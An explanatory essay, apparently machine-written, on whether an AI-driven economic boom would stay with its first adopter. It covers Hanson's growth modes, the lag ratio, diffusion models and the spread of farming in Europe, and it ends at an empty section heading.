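# Will an AI growth boom stay where it starts? Diffusion lag compared with doubling time

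## Growth modes and the gains of those who started them

A growth mode is a long period in which an economy grows at a roughly steady rate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, counts three in human history: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew far faster in each than in the one before. Hanson thinks a fourth could follow, most likely caused by machine intelligence, and that output might then double in weeks or months instead of the decade or two it takes now.

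The economy where a new growth mode begins is the leader, and the economies that take it up later are the followers. Until the followers use the new technology as fully as the leader does, they grow at the old pace while the leader grows at the new one, so the gap between them widens. How much it widens depends on the diffusion lag, which is the time between the leader's use of a technology and a follower's use of it to the same degree, and on the leader's doubling time, which is the time it takes to double its output. The lag divided by the doubling time is the lag ratio, the number of times the leader's output doubles before the follower catches up in using the technology. A thirty-year lag matters little if the leader's output doubles every thousand years, but it covers thirty doublings if the leader's output doubles every year.

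### Hunting, farming, industry

The usual doubling times for past growth modes come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000). Hanson wanted to describe two million years of world output with a handful of growth rates. Nobody recorded output for nearly all of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had inferred it from population, assuming that people near subsistence consume about the same amount per head in any century. Hanson took De Long's series, used newer population estimates for prehistory, and ended up with 54 data points.

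His simplest model adds up several sectors, each with its own fixed doubling time:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

W is world output at time t, each D is a doubling time, and each A is a sector's starting size. A young sector with a short doubling time adds little to world growth at first because it is so small. Suppose a farming economy that doubles every 900 years contains an industrial sector that doubles every 15. When industry reaches a tenth of output, total output grows by about half a per cent a year, a rate at which it would double in about 130 years. So during a transition the world's doubling time is much longer than the leader's, and the lag ratio should use the leader's.

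The sum fitted the data well with four terms, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no known way of life and only smoothed the transition from farming to industry. Hanson therefore tried combining an old mode x and a new mode y in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which is the plain sum when a = 1. A large a gives an abrupt switch to whichever mode is bigger, and an a near zero gives a slow blend. He estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, a sharp change, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry his estimate was 0.094, a slow blend. Better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming, so the two grew together for a long time.

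| Mode | World doubling time, simple sum | World doubling time, CES | When it became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 to 4900 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | (not needed) | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903 (sum) or 2020 (CES) |

The two doubling times for industry differ because one includes the older mode of growth. In the CES version, the world was still in the middle of its long transition to industry when Hanson wrote. The 15-year doubling time at the time therefore reflected a mix of the old and new modes, while the new mode alone has a doubling time of 6.3 years.

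### What a fourth mode might look like

Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would resemble an earlier one. In the CES model, each mode doubled roughly 150 to 240 times faster than its predecessor, counting the slow growth of animal brains before humans as a mode. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives a much wider range, from about eighteen days to four years.

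In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson settled on a doubling time of a week to a month. The article's own inputs give a longer range. It starts from a 15-year doubling time and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, which gives a new doubling time of about three weeks to three months. Starting from the 6.3-year figure instead gives between nine days and five weeks. A doubling time of a few months is therefore as consistent with Hanson's method as one of a few weeks.

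The same article explains why he looks to machine intelligence. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small share of a rich economy, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would barely move the total. Wages make up about two-thirds of income. Only something that replaces or greatly improves human labour could speed up everything at once. (Hanson expected this to come from software copies of human brains, which is a long way from today's trained models.)

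Hanson tested this kind of extrapolation using only data up to 1900. His simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. At its 2020 crossover, the CES model implies a world doubling time of twelve or thirteen years, but world output took nineteen years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Hanson (2000), the December revision of the paper, claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

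### The quarrel over the data

Some researchers doubt that the early figures are reliable enough to support these claims. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the sources for premodern growth in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), including archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not yet analysed, and called most of the data "extremely unreliable". The figures for 10,000 to 400 BC in an influential paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel mainly questioned Kremer's claim that growth has sped up in proportion to the size of the economy ever since farming began. He found little support for it and thought a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fit the evidence at least as well. That is compatible with Hanson's account of distinct growth modes, but does little to support his numbers.

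David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, takes nearly the opposite view. He models history since 10,000 BC as superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. His best estimate is that the growth rate rises by nearly half each time world output doubles. The farming and industrial revolutions appear as only small deviations from that curve. Taken literally, the curve reaches infinite output, with a median date of 2047. Roodman interprets this as a sign that the system is unstable, not as a forecast.

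His own test, however, is evidence against a perfectly smooth curve and points to a break with the past in the nineteenth century. In an account for Open Philanthropy, he reports fitting the model to the years before 1820 and using it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. When he repeated the exercise for the next two data points, 1870 and 1913, output was above the 90th percentile both times. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

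Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a long reply to Garfinkel, defended continuous acceleration on other grounds. He pointed out that three separate exponentials fit the period after 1500 badly, even though they have more adjustable numbers than one curve and ought to fit better. He also thought that average doubling times before 1 AD might have been about 2,000 years. Hanson's 900 years for farming is best read as somewhere between several centuries and two millennia. An error of that size matters little when comparing farming with industry, because industry grew so much faster. It matters more for the forecast of a fourth mode, which extrapolates from two or three jumps whose sizes depend on these doubling times.

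### Smaller prizes for going first

In June 2008 Hanson examined how much those who started each growth mode gained from it, in *History of Transition Inequality*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The first multicellular lineage was probably tiny, and its descendants came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Early humans went through bottlenecks of at most a few thousand individuals, from whom everyone now living descends. The first farmers also did well, but their gains were less overwhelming. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have supplied 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, with the rest coming from locals who learned to farm fast enough to survive.

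For industry he found a smaller gain still. Western Europe had about 18 per cent of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4 per cent now. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of humanity descends from those Western Europeans, and concluded that their gain in descendants was less than a factor of 2.5. (Half divided by 18 per cent is nearer 2.8, and the half is a guess to begin with.)

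The pattern is suggestive, but the measure changes from metabolism to ancestry to population shares. Hanson conceded that Western Europe had gained more in GDP. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that the inequality that matters is inequality of power. Another argued that farming and industry spread as ideas, so nobody should expect the inventors' descendants to take over. These objections are strong if the question is about output. Industry can raise a country's income per head far above that of other countries without giving its people more descendants, so counting descendants would miss the gain.

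A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three explanations for the shrinking gains. One is that each doubling has spanned fewer human generations. If a generation is 25 years, a doubling took about 9,000 generations in the hunting era, about 36 in the farming era and less than one in the industrial era. Lineages displace one another over generations, so an advantage that lasts for one doubling now has fewer generations in which to spread. Hanson admitted that this explanation is sensitive to changes in generation time, which AI would change drastically. Software copies itself in hours or less, so if copies of a program count as its offspring, the number of generations per doubling rises sharply.

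He put more weight on information sharing. When lineages can learn from one another, a new insight can spread without its holders displacing everyone else. This fits a conjecture in his growth paper that the real novelty of the industrial era was a network of specialists who spread knowledge by publishing it. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, the same pace as growth in his industrial mode.

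The last explanation is interdependence, which makes it harder for competitors who need each other's goods and ideas to displace each other. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, according to Hanson, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. As the world becomes interdependent on larger scales, a small group should find it harder to take most of the gains. He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, not a world takeover by an AI in somebody's basement.

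### An assumption about the head start

The argument about generations depends on Hanson's supposition that the first mover's advantage, the time before others find similar innovations, might be "some fixed ratio of a doubling time". This is an early form of the lag ratio, with the added assumption that it stays constant. If it does, followers who were half a doubling behind in the farming era will be half a doubling behind in an AI era, and their output will fall short of the leader's by the same proportion however fast the leader grows. Hanson gives no evidence for this assumption in the post. If lags shrink proportionally less than doubling times, the ratio rises with each faster growth mode.

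A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined a sceptical nation that needs one generation to get over its fear of human-level AI. He argued that a delay of one generation didn't matter for agriculture and mattered little for industry, but that with AI it could give a few societies a huge advantage over the many. Hanson's figures suggest that he understated the effect for industry. Thirty years is about a thirtieth of a farming doubling time, but it is two industrial doublings, and it would be 360 doublings if output doubled every month. No boom would continue undisturbed for that long, so the last figure only illustrates how long a generation is compared with a one-month doubling time.

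Another reader argued that an AI would be easier to keep secret than a farming or industrial technique. A rival who gets hold of a plough or a loom can work out how it was made, but an AI can stay on its owner's server, where outsiders see what it does and never see the code. The owner could even send it out in robots with tamper-proof hardware. Hanson himself had assumed in IEEE Spectrum that "strong security would prevent bootleg copies" of machine minds. But a rival who cannot copy the system may still build a similar one independently, and Hanson's wording about others finding "similar innovations" allows for that.

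Hanson argued in his general defence that people always find reasons to treat the case in front of them as exceptional, and that forecasts from past cases tend to beat forecasts from the details of the case at hand. This is a fair warning, but he had perhaps four past cases, measured in different units, and none involved a technology that its owner could use worldwide without handing it over.

### What "local" means

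Whether a boom stays where it starts depends on whether that place is a firm, a country, or a bloc of countries that trade and share technology among themselves and keep outsiders at a distance. Hanson's debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky includes a thought experiment about a firm called UberTool, whose costs fall so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. If Hanson is right about Britain and Western Europe, the Industrial Revolution spread quickly beyond Britain but much more slowly beyond Western Europe.

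Both the diffusion lag and the doubling time depend on whether the unit is a firm, a country or a bloc. Two firms in one city hire from the same pool of engineers and buy from the same suppliers, so the lag between them is probably short. Between rival blocs with closed borders it could be long. A firm can double its sales far faster than any national economy can double, but Hanson notes that such fast growth almost always slows once the size of the whole economy limits it. A firm also has to buy power, machines and materials, so its suppliers share in the boom. A large country or a bloc can supply most of its own needs and so keep the growth at home for longer.

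A boom can also be large locally before it shows up in world figures. Christiano, in his reply to Garfinkel, imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. Until then, world statistics would look almost normal, though a firm or country that held most of the sector would already have doubled several times.

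## The ratio and the gap it implies between leader and follower

Whether a leader's early gains last depends on how soon others adopt the same technology. The argument that a fast enough boom stays where it starts has five premises.

1. A new growth mode begins in one economy, the leader, whose output then doubles every T years.
2. The followers take up the new technology after a diffusion lag of L years.
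3. Until their own boom begins, the followers grow at the old pace, which is slow enough to ignore.
4. After that they retrace the leader's path, L years behind.
5. Each faster growth mode shortens T by a larger factor than it shortens L.

If all five hold, a head start is worth more in each faster mode, and in a very fast one the leader could end up producing most of the world's output.

The size of the gap follows arithmetically from the first four premises. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth, a claim about how technology spreads. Hanson in effect denies it when he supposes, on Overcoming Bias, that a first mover's advantage lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) defends something close to the fifth premise. He started from Christiano's remark that the AI transition would be like the Industrial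 Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a nation thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, so at those higher speeds a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Thirty years is two doublings if output doubles every 15 years, as is three years if output doubles every year and a half. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because the people and institutions involved would stay much the same.

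### From a lag to a lead factor

Suppose the leader's boom began t years ago. Its output has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T) since then. The follower's boom began L years later, so the follower's output has grown by 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing the leader's growth by the follower's gives the lead factor:

lead factor = 2^(t/T) ÷ 2^((t − L)/T) = 2^(L/T) = 2^R

The lag ratio R is the diffusion lag divided by the doubling time. The proportional gap between leader and follower stops widening once the follower's own boom is under way, because it no longer depends on how much time has passed. If the leader's output doubles every three years and the lag is six years, R is 2 and the leader produces four times as much as it would have if it had started when the follower did.

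The lead factor measures only the effect of the head start. A leader that began at a tenth of the follower's size and gained a lead factor of 4 would still produce less than half as much as the follower.

Premise 3 is easy to relax. If output doubled every T₀ years under the old mode, the exponent becomes L/T − L/T₀. With an old doubling time of 24 years, a new one of two years and a lag of six years, the lead factor is 8 if the old growth is ignored and 6.7 if it is included. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), a technical note for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the corrected factor as e^(BD), where D is the lag and B is the amount that AI adds to the yearly growth rate. Its central case for poor countries, a lag of ten years and a boost of 16 percentage points, gives a factor of 4.95.

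A lag equal to the leader's doubling time (R = 1) does not mark a boundary between booms that spread and booms that stay local. The lead factor rises smoothly through that point, from 1.87 at R = 0.9 to 2 at R = 1 and 2.14 at R = 1.1. A factor of 2 is also smaller than some gaps that exist now. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives output per head in 2022 as about $52,000 in the United States, $19,000 in China and $7,000 in India. The American figure is 2.7 times the Chinese one, which is the gap a lag ratio of about 1.5 would produce, yet the United States does not dominate China. So technology can spread more slowly than the leader doubles without the leader coming to dominate the world. For that, the lag would have to cover several doublings, and how many depends on the leader's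 size at the start.

### The leader's starting share

Let s be the leader's share of world output before the boom, so that everyone else together has 1 − s. The head start multiplies the leader's part by 2^R relative to the rest, and the leader's new share is

s·2^R ÷ (s·2^R + 1 − s)

| Lag ratio | Lead factor | Share of a leader that began at 2% | Share of a leader that began at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
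| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | 7.5% | 57% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 84% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 95% | 99.7% |

A leader that starts with a share s of world output needs a lag ratio of log₂((1 − s)/s) to reach half of it. That ratio is 1.6 for a country that starts at 25 per cent, roughly the share of the United States today, and 5.6 for one that starts at 2 per cent, the share of a medium-sized economy. A technology that makes a large country dominant could therefore make a small country rich without making it dominant, even if the lag is the same.

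Forethought applies similar reasoning to the United States. It estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. Eight times the current US share of 25 per cent would exceed total world output, so the eightfold rise must apply to the ratio between the leader's output and everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3. Multiplied by eight, it becomes 8 to 3, a share of 73 per cent, which is also what the share formula gives for a lag ratio of 3.

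Starting size matters even more for a firm. Forethought imagines a company that has the best AI to itself for nine months and begins with $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months, or 56 per cent of the total. If the stock doubled once a year, which Forethought thought likelier just after AI could do all human work, it would reach only $1.7 trillion in the same time. Forethought later added that faster doubling now seemed more plausible, because the company could use much stronger AI by then. With the same nine-month head start, the difference in T changes the final stock by a factor of 300.

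The formula treats the rest of the world as a single follower with one lag, but some countries will follow much faster than others. Suppose the leader starts at 25 per cent of output, half of the remainder belongs to close followers with a lag ratio of 1, and the other half belongs to distant ones with a lag ratio of 4. The leader then ends up with 54 per cent, the close followers with 41 per cent and the distant ones with 5 per cent. The formula with the average ratio of 2.5 would give the leader 65 per cent. The close followers limit the leader's share, and both gain share mostly from the distant countries. Hanson saw the same pattern in the Industrial Revolution.

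### When the leader's growth changes

A boom starts, may speed up, and may end. Latham-Proença gives a formula for the gap in all these cases. If b(t) is the growth that the new technology adds to the leader's old growth rate at time t, then

ln(lead factor) = the sum of b over the last L years

or, written as an integral, ∫ b(u) du from u = t − L to u = t. The follower has already received all the extra growth that the leader had up to L years ago, and none of the extra growth since. So only the last L years count. When b is constant, the sum is b·L, which brings back the simple formula.

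Suppose the leader's output doubles every year for ten years and then stops growing, and the follower takes the same path four years later. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2 after one year and by a factor of 16 after four. The factor stays at 16 until the tenth year because both economies are doubling every year. The follower then doubles four more times and closes the gap by the fourteenth year.

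The gap widens when the leader is growing faster than it was L years earlier, narrows when it is growing more slowly, and stays the same when its growth is steady. Followers that have adopted a technology don't catch up in income if they grow only as fast as the leader. Forethought gives the example of the United States, whose output is about eight times Britain's and will still be eight times Britain's in a century if both grow at the same rate. To close a gap, followers have to grow faster than the leader, either because the leader slows down or because they shorten the lag. If the leader doubled every year, a follower that cut its lag from four years to two over a four-year period would have to double six times while the leader doubled four times.

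The length of the boom also limits the lead factor. If output doubles only eight times before land, energy or something else stops it, the lead factor cannot exceed 2⁸, or 256, however long the lag. The sceptical nation that waits a generation would therefore miss the whole boom, but it would fall behind by a factor of at most 256.

If growth keeps accelerating, even a constant lag produces a widening gap. Suppose the leader's successive doublings take four years, two years, one year and six months, and a follower takes the same path two years later. The leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4 after the first doubling, 2 after the second, 2.8 after the third and 4.8 after the fourth. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. At full speed they are still three seconds apart, but the distance between them is much greater.

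He brought up the cars to correct his own mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If AI lets it find 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months behind. So the lag shrinks along with the doubling time, and the lag ratio may not rise.

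How long the leader's lead in time lasts depends on where its ideas come from. If every project makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret, the lead stays constant, as with the cars. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that the leader would make perhaps a tenth of its discoveries itself and take the rest from public research that everyone can use. The lead in time then shrinks sharply, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. He still thought a world-dominating lead possible, for instance if a single company did 30 per cent of the important research. But he said his original argument was wrong, and that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

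### Fixed lags and proportional catch-up

In the model so far, the follower copies the leader after a fixed delay. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, set out this model and a rival to it to explain why education matters for growth. They thought better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques earlier because they could judge the information in farm journals for themselves, while less-educated farmers sensibly waited until their neighbours had succeeded.

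In Nelson and Phelps's fixed-lag model, the technology in use today equals the best technology known w years ago, and education shortens w. If the best technology improves at a steady rate, the ratio of the best technology to the technology in use grows exponentially with w, as the lead factor does. Their index measures technology rather than output, but in steady growth output per worker rises in step with it.

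They called this model "not altogether satisfactory", since it was unreasonable to suppose that the delay had nothing to do with how profitable the unused techniques were. Their proportional model has the follower close a constant fraction of the remaining gap each year:

dA/dt = c·(F − A)

F is the frontier technology, A is what the follower uses, and c is the catch-up rate. If c is 0.1 a year, the follower works through a tenth of the gap each year, so a wider gap means more progress. The gap settles where the follower's technology grows as fast as the frontier. If the frontier grows at rate g, that happens when g·A = c·(F − A), which gives F/A = 1 + g/c. The growth rate g is 0.69/T, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Taking 1/c as the lag L, the gap is

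F/A = 1 + 0.69R

At R = 1, the proportional model gives a gap of 1.7 and the fixed-lag model gives 2. At R = 10, the proportional model gives about 8 and the fixed-lag model gives about 1,000.

Both models have the same average delay, so the difference comes from how the delays are spread. In the solution to the proportional equation, the follower's technology is a weighted average of past frontier levels, as if each technique still to arrive had the same chance of arriving in any given year. With an average delay of ten years, about a tenth of new techniques arrive within the first year. If the frontier doubles every year, those early arrivals add far more to the follower's technology than everything it adopted long ago. With a fixed lag, nothing arrives early, and the follower's technology is the frontier of ten years earlier.

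A follower in the proportional model is therefore less far behind in calendar time when growth is fast. With an average delay of ten years per technique, the follower's overall level matches the frontier of about eight years ago if the frontier doubles every 15 years. The follower is only three years behind if the frontier doubles every year, and a little over six months behind if it doubles every month. Measured in doublings, though, the lag still increases slowly as growth speeds up, from about half a doubling to three and then to more than six. Applying lags measured in a slowly growing world unchanged to a fast-growing one assumes the fixed-lag model.

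The proportional model is optimistic about followers, because a country's catch-up growth rises without limit as it falls further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared it with a logistic model, in which distance also makes copying harder because a poor country may lack the equipment and skills to use frontier methods at all. In the logistic model, a follower's growth from copying is c·(1 − A/F), which can never exceed c. If the leader grows faster than that and the follower has no other source of growth, the follower falls behind without limit. With L again equal to 1/c, this happens when R exceeds 1.44, a threshold that the proportional model does not have.

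| Lag ratio | Gap with a fixed lag | Gap with proportional catch-up | Gap with logistic catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.8 | grows without limit |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 | grows without limit |

When the diffusion lag is short compared with the doubling time, the models' predictions are indistinguishable, so evidence from eras when output doubled over centuries cannot show which model is right. The predictions start to differ at about the ratios where the gap between leader and follower becomes large enough to matter.

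Benhabib and Spiegel tested the logistic and proportional forms on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The data favoured the logistic form. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to grow faster than the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is limited evidence because they derived the threshold from the same growth figures. They acknowledged that it was not a formal test, and their paper was a preliminary draft. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below it. But the threshold depends on how fast the leader grows. If American productivity grew ten times faster, many more countries would be below the threshold unless they also learned to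 copy much faster.

### Which kind of catch-up to expect

Fixed lags are typical of things that take a set time however large the reward, such as building a power station, training engineers or waiting for an export ban to expire. Proportional catch-up better describes ideas that leak out through many channels, some within days and some after years, and also adoption by many independent firms. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes how users with technical expertise or a taste for risk usually adopt first, mainstream users follow once the technology is proven, and cautious users come last. A country made up of such firms has a spread of lags, and its quickest firms raise the national average.

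When production needs several inputs together, the slowest to arrive determines the follower's lag, and inputs that arrive earlier help only if they are useful by themselves. A follower that copies an AI program within a week but needs four years to build the electricity supply for it has, in effect, a fixed lag of four years. Nelson and Phelps suggested combining their two models so that adoption would depend on both a technique's age and its profitability, and a combination like that is probably closest to the truth.

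Latham-Proença instead derives a lag from prices. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. In a poorer country, workers cost less, and machines cost more to run because finance is expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce, so firms switch later. If the cost of doing a task by machine halves every h years, and the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is x times higher in the poorer country, the lag is h·log₂(x) years. A country with a ratio eight times higher would lag by nine years if costs halved every three years, and by three years if they halved every year.

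In this model the lag shrinks exactly as fast as technology speeds up. If the leader's doubling time shrank in the same proportion, the lag ratio would stay constant, as Hanson assumed. This is the best theoretical support for his assumption, but it covers only when adoption becomes profitable. Latham-Proença notes that real lags also include the time it takes to install equipment and reorganise work, and nothing in the price calculation shortens that time.

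### What the lead factor takes for granted

The formula 2^R holds only if the follower eventually gets the whole of the leader's boom. A country might instead adopt every new technology but use each one less widely, and so grow more slowly for good. Suppose the leader doubles every year and the follower, once its boom begins, doubles every 15 months. Ten years after the follower's boom begins, the leader has doubled ten more times and the follower eight, so the gap is four times what the original head start created, and it would keep widening. Latham-Proença approximates this kind of shortfall by adding a few years to the lag, while acknowledging that no lag can reproduce it exactly.

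The formula also treats each economy as isolated. Latham-Proença's model has no trade, migration, capital flows or foreign ownership of AI, and he says that any of these could widen or narrow the gap. Trade could narrow it if the leader needs foreign chips or machinery, because its suppliers may limit its growth while earning money from the boom. But the leader's firms could also buy foreign factories and run them with their own AI. The output would then count as the follower's while much of the profit went to the leader, so comparing the two countries' output would understate the leader's gains. Forethought argues that where two countries trade extensively, the unit that matters is their combined economy. In that case we learn little from the lag between them and more from the lag between their bloc and outsiders.

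Another assumption is that an economy's growth depends only on how long ago its boom began. If larger economies grew faster because of their size, the follower would no longer retrace the leader's path, and the gap could widen even if the follower copied everything with the same lag.

Finally, the lag depends partly on choices. Leaders can sell or hide their technology, and followers can spend more on copying it when the gains are larger. The lags that economists have measured come from tractors, telephones and the internet, whose rewards were small compared with those of an economy that doubles every year. Latham-Proença expects huge returns to speed up adoption where the obstacle is a lack of incentive, but to do little where it is a shortage of power or skills, or a world supply of machines that goes first to the countries with the highest wages.

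## Farming and industry: what the ratio was and who gained

Archaeologists can date the first fields in a region, and economic historians can estimate when a country's output began to double faster. From these dates we can roughly estimate the lag ratio for farming and for industry, and check whether the leader in each case pulled as far ahead as the lead factor predicts.

### Three thousand years across Europe

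The spread of farming from the Near East into Europe is the best measured. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, gathered radiocarbon dates for the earliest farming at 735 sites in the Near East, Anatolia and Europe. They measured each site's distance from a set of possible birthplaces of farming and, for each one, fitted a straight line through distance and date. The slope gives the speed of the advance, which was 0.6 to 1.3 km a year for every birthplace they tried. The area that fitted best was northern Mesopotamia and the northern Levant, near the site of Çayönü in what is now south-east Turkey.

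London lies about 3,400 km from Çayönü. At 1 km a year, farming would have taken 3,400 years to get there, or between 2,600 and 5,700 years across the range of speeds. Pinhasi and colleagues estimate that it took more than 3,000 years, or about 100 human generations, to reach north-west Europe. Three thousand years is a cautious figure for the lag, because they date the start of the spread to between 9500 and 8000 BC, and cereal farming reached Britain only around 4000 BC. Those dates would make the British lag 4,000 to 5,500 years.

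The average speed includes some long pauses. Farmers lived on Cyprus by about 8200 BC but took almost another thousand years to reach Crete, although people in the region already used boats regularly. In the north, the farming frontier stopped just short of Denmark around 5200 BC and stayed there for over a millennium (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025, *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*). After about 4000 BC it moved quickly as far as central Sweden. Foragers and farmers had dealt with each other across that frontier for centuries, so the foragers must have known about farming long before anyone farmed in Denmark. Part of the delay may have come from the time crops needed to adapt to a colder climate, which Pinhasi and colleagues give as the reason farming came late to the Alps and Scandinavia.

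### A doubling time of 900 years or of 20

The doubling time is harder to settle than the lag. Hanson's figure in IEEE Spectrum is about 900 years, an average over most of the farming era. With a lag of 3,000 years, the lag ratio is 3,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 3.3 and the lead factor is 2^3.3, or about 10.

People who had just taken up farming multiplied much faster than that. Cereals gave them energy-rich food, and settled mothers had children closer together. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an analysis of 200 cemeteries which suggests that the average number of children per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. In *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans*, Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović (2016) expect a newly farming population to grow by 1 to 2 per cent a year, doubling every 35 to 70 years. Pinhasi and colleagues used a higher rate of 2.9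 to 3.5 per cent a year, taken from anthropological records, which means doubling every 20 to 24 years.

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* estimates that prehistoric populations grew by 0.04 per cent a year over the long run, doubling about every 1,700 years. It uses the number of dated remains from each period as a rough measure of the population at the time.

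| Growth rate used | Doubling time | Lag ratio for a lag of 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Radiocarbon average, 0.04% a year | 1,700 years | 1.7 |
| Hanson's average for the farming era | 900 years | 3.3 |
| Newly farming populations, 1 to 2% a year | 35 to 70 years | 43 to 87 |
| Growth in Pinhasi and colleagues' model, 2.9 to 3.5% a year | 20 to 24 years | 126 to 152 |

The choice of doubling time changes the ratio nearly a hundredfold. The radiocarbon study also found that societies turning to farming grew at the same rate as foraging societies of the time. On that finding alone, a head start would have given farming societies no advantage, because the lead factor depends on how much faster the leader grows than it did before.

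Both the slow and the fast rates can be right, because the fast growth did not last. Porčić and colleagues studied 72 radiocarbon dates from 21 sites in Serbia. The number of dates climbs steeply after farming arrives around 6200 BC, peaks around 6000 BC, dips, peaks again around 5650 BC and drops sharply after 5500 BC. The sample is small, and they suspect that the early peak partly reflects archaeologists' preference for dating the oldest sites. But other regions have a similar history. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean and finds growth from about 6100 BC, a peak some 600 years later and then a decline of about a thousand years. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compares radiocarbon dates with the share of young people in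 cemeteries, which rises when a population is growing. Both indicate faster growth after farming arrived.

Porčić and colleagues attribute the end of the boom to rising deaths. Settled people lived among their own waste, caught new diseases, weaned their babies earlier and ate a less varied diet, until deaths caught up with births. Land also set a limit. Models of the period commonly assume that farming supports about twenty times as many people as foraging on the same land. Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, which takes about a century at 3 per cent a year and 150 to 300 years at 1 to 2 per cent. So the boom in any one valley ended thousands of years before farming reached the Atlantic.

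The farmed valley would therefore have been about twenty times as crowded as a forest where people still hunted, a lead factor far below the 2⁴³ or 2¹⁵⁰ that lag ratios of 43 and 150 might suggest. The gap would have lasted a long time, until farmers reached the forest and filled it too.

Hanson's average has a different weakness, because the ratio of 3.3 it gives may be too high for the long run. The slow growth after the first burst came from later improvements, such as better crops and tools, which need not have taken 3,000 years to cross Europe. Pinhasi and colleagues note that pottery spread faster than farming had, so the lag for later improvements was probably shorter than the lag for farming itself.

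### Faster growth and a faster frontier

In one respect the lag and the doubling time were not independent. Pinhasi and colleagues used a model in which farming spreads because farmers' children settle a little further out and have large families of their own. The speed of the frontier is

v = √(a·m/G) ÷ (1 + a·G/2)

where a is the yearly growth rate of the population, m is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and G is the length of a generation. Their data gave 900 to 2,200 km² for m, meaning that people typically settled 30 to 47 km from where they grew up, and 29 to 35 years for G. The formula then gives 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, close to the measured speed.

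With a growth rate of 3 per cent a year, an m of 1,500 km² and a generation of 32 years, the population doubles every 23 years and the frontier advances 0.8 km a year. At a quarter of that growth rate, the population doubles every 92 years and the frontier still advances 0.53 km a year. Quadrupling the growth rate therefore cuts the doubling time to a quarter but the lag only by about a third, so the ratio of lag to doubling time over the distance to London rises from about 70 to about 180.

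The argument for local booms relies on this pattern, which depends on people carrying the technology with them when they move. Their spread is limited because children will only move so far from home. A technique that people can learn from a neighbour or a book isn't limited in this way.

### Who gained from farming

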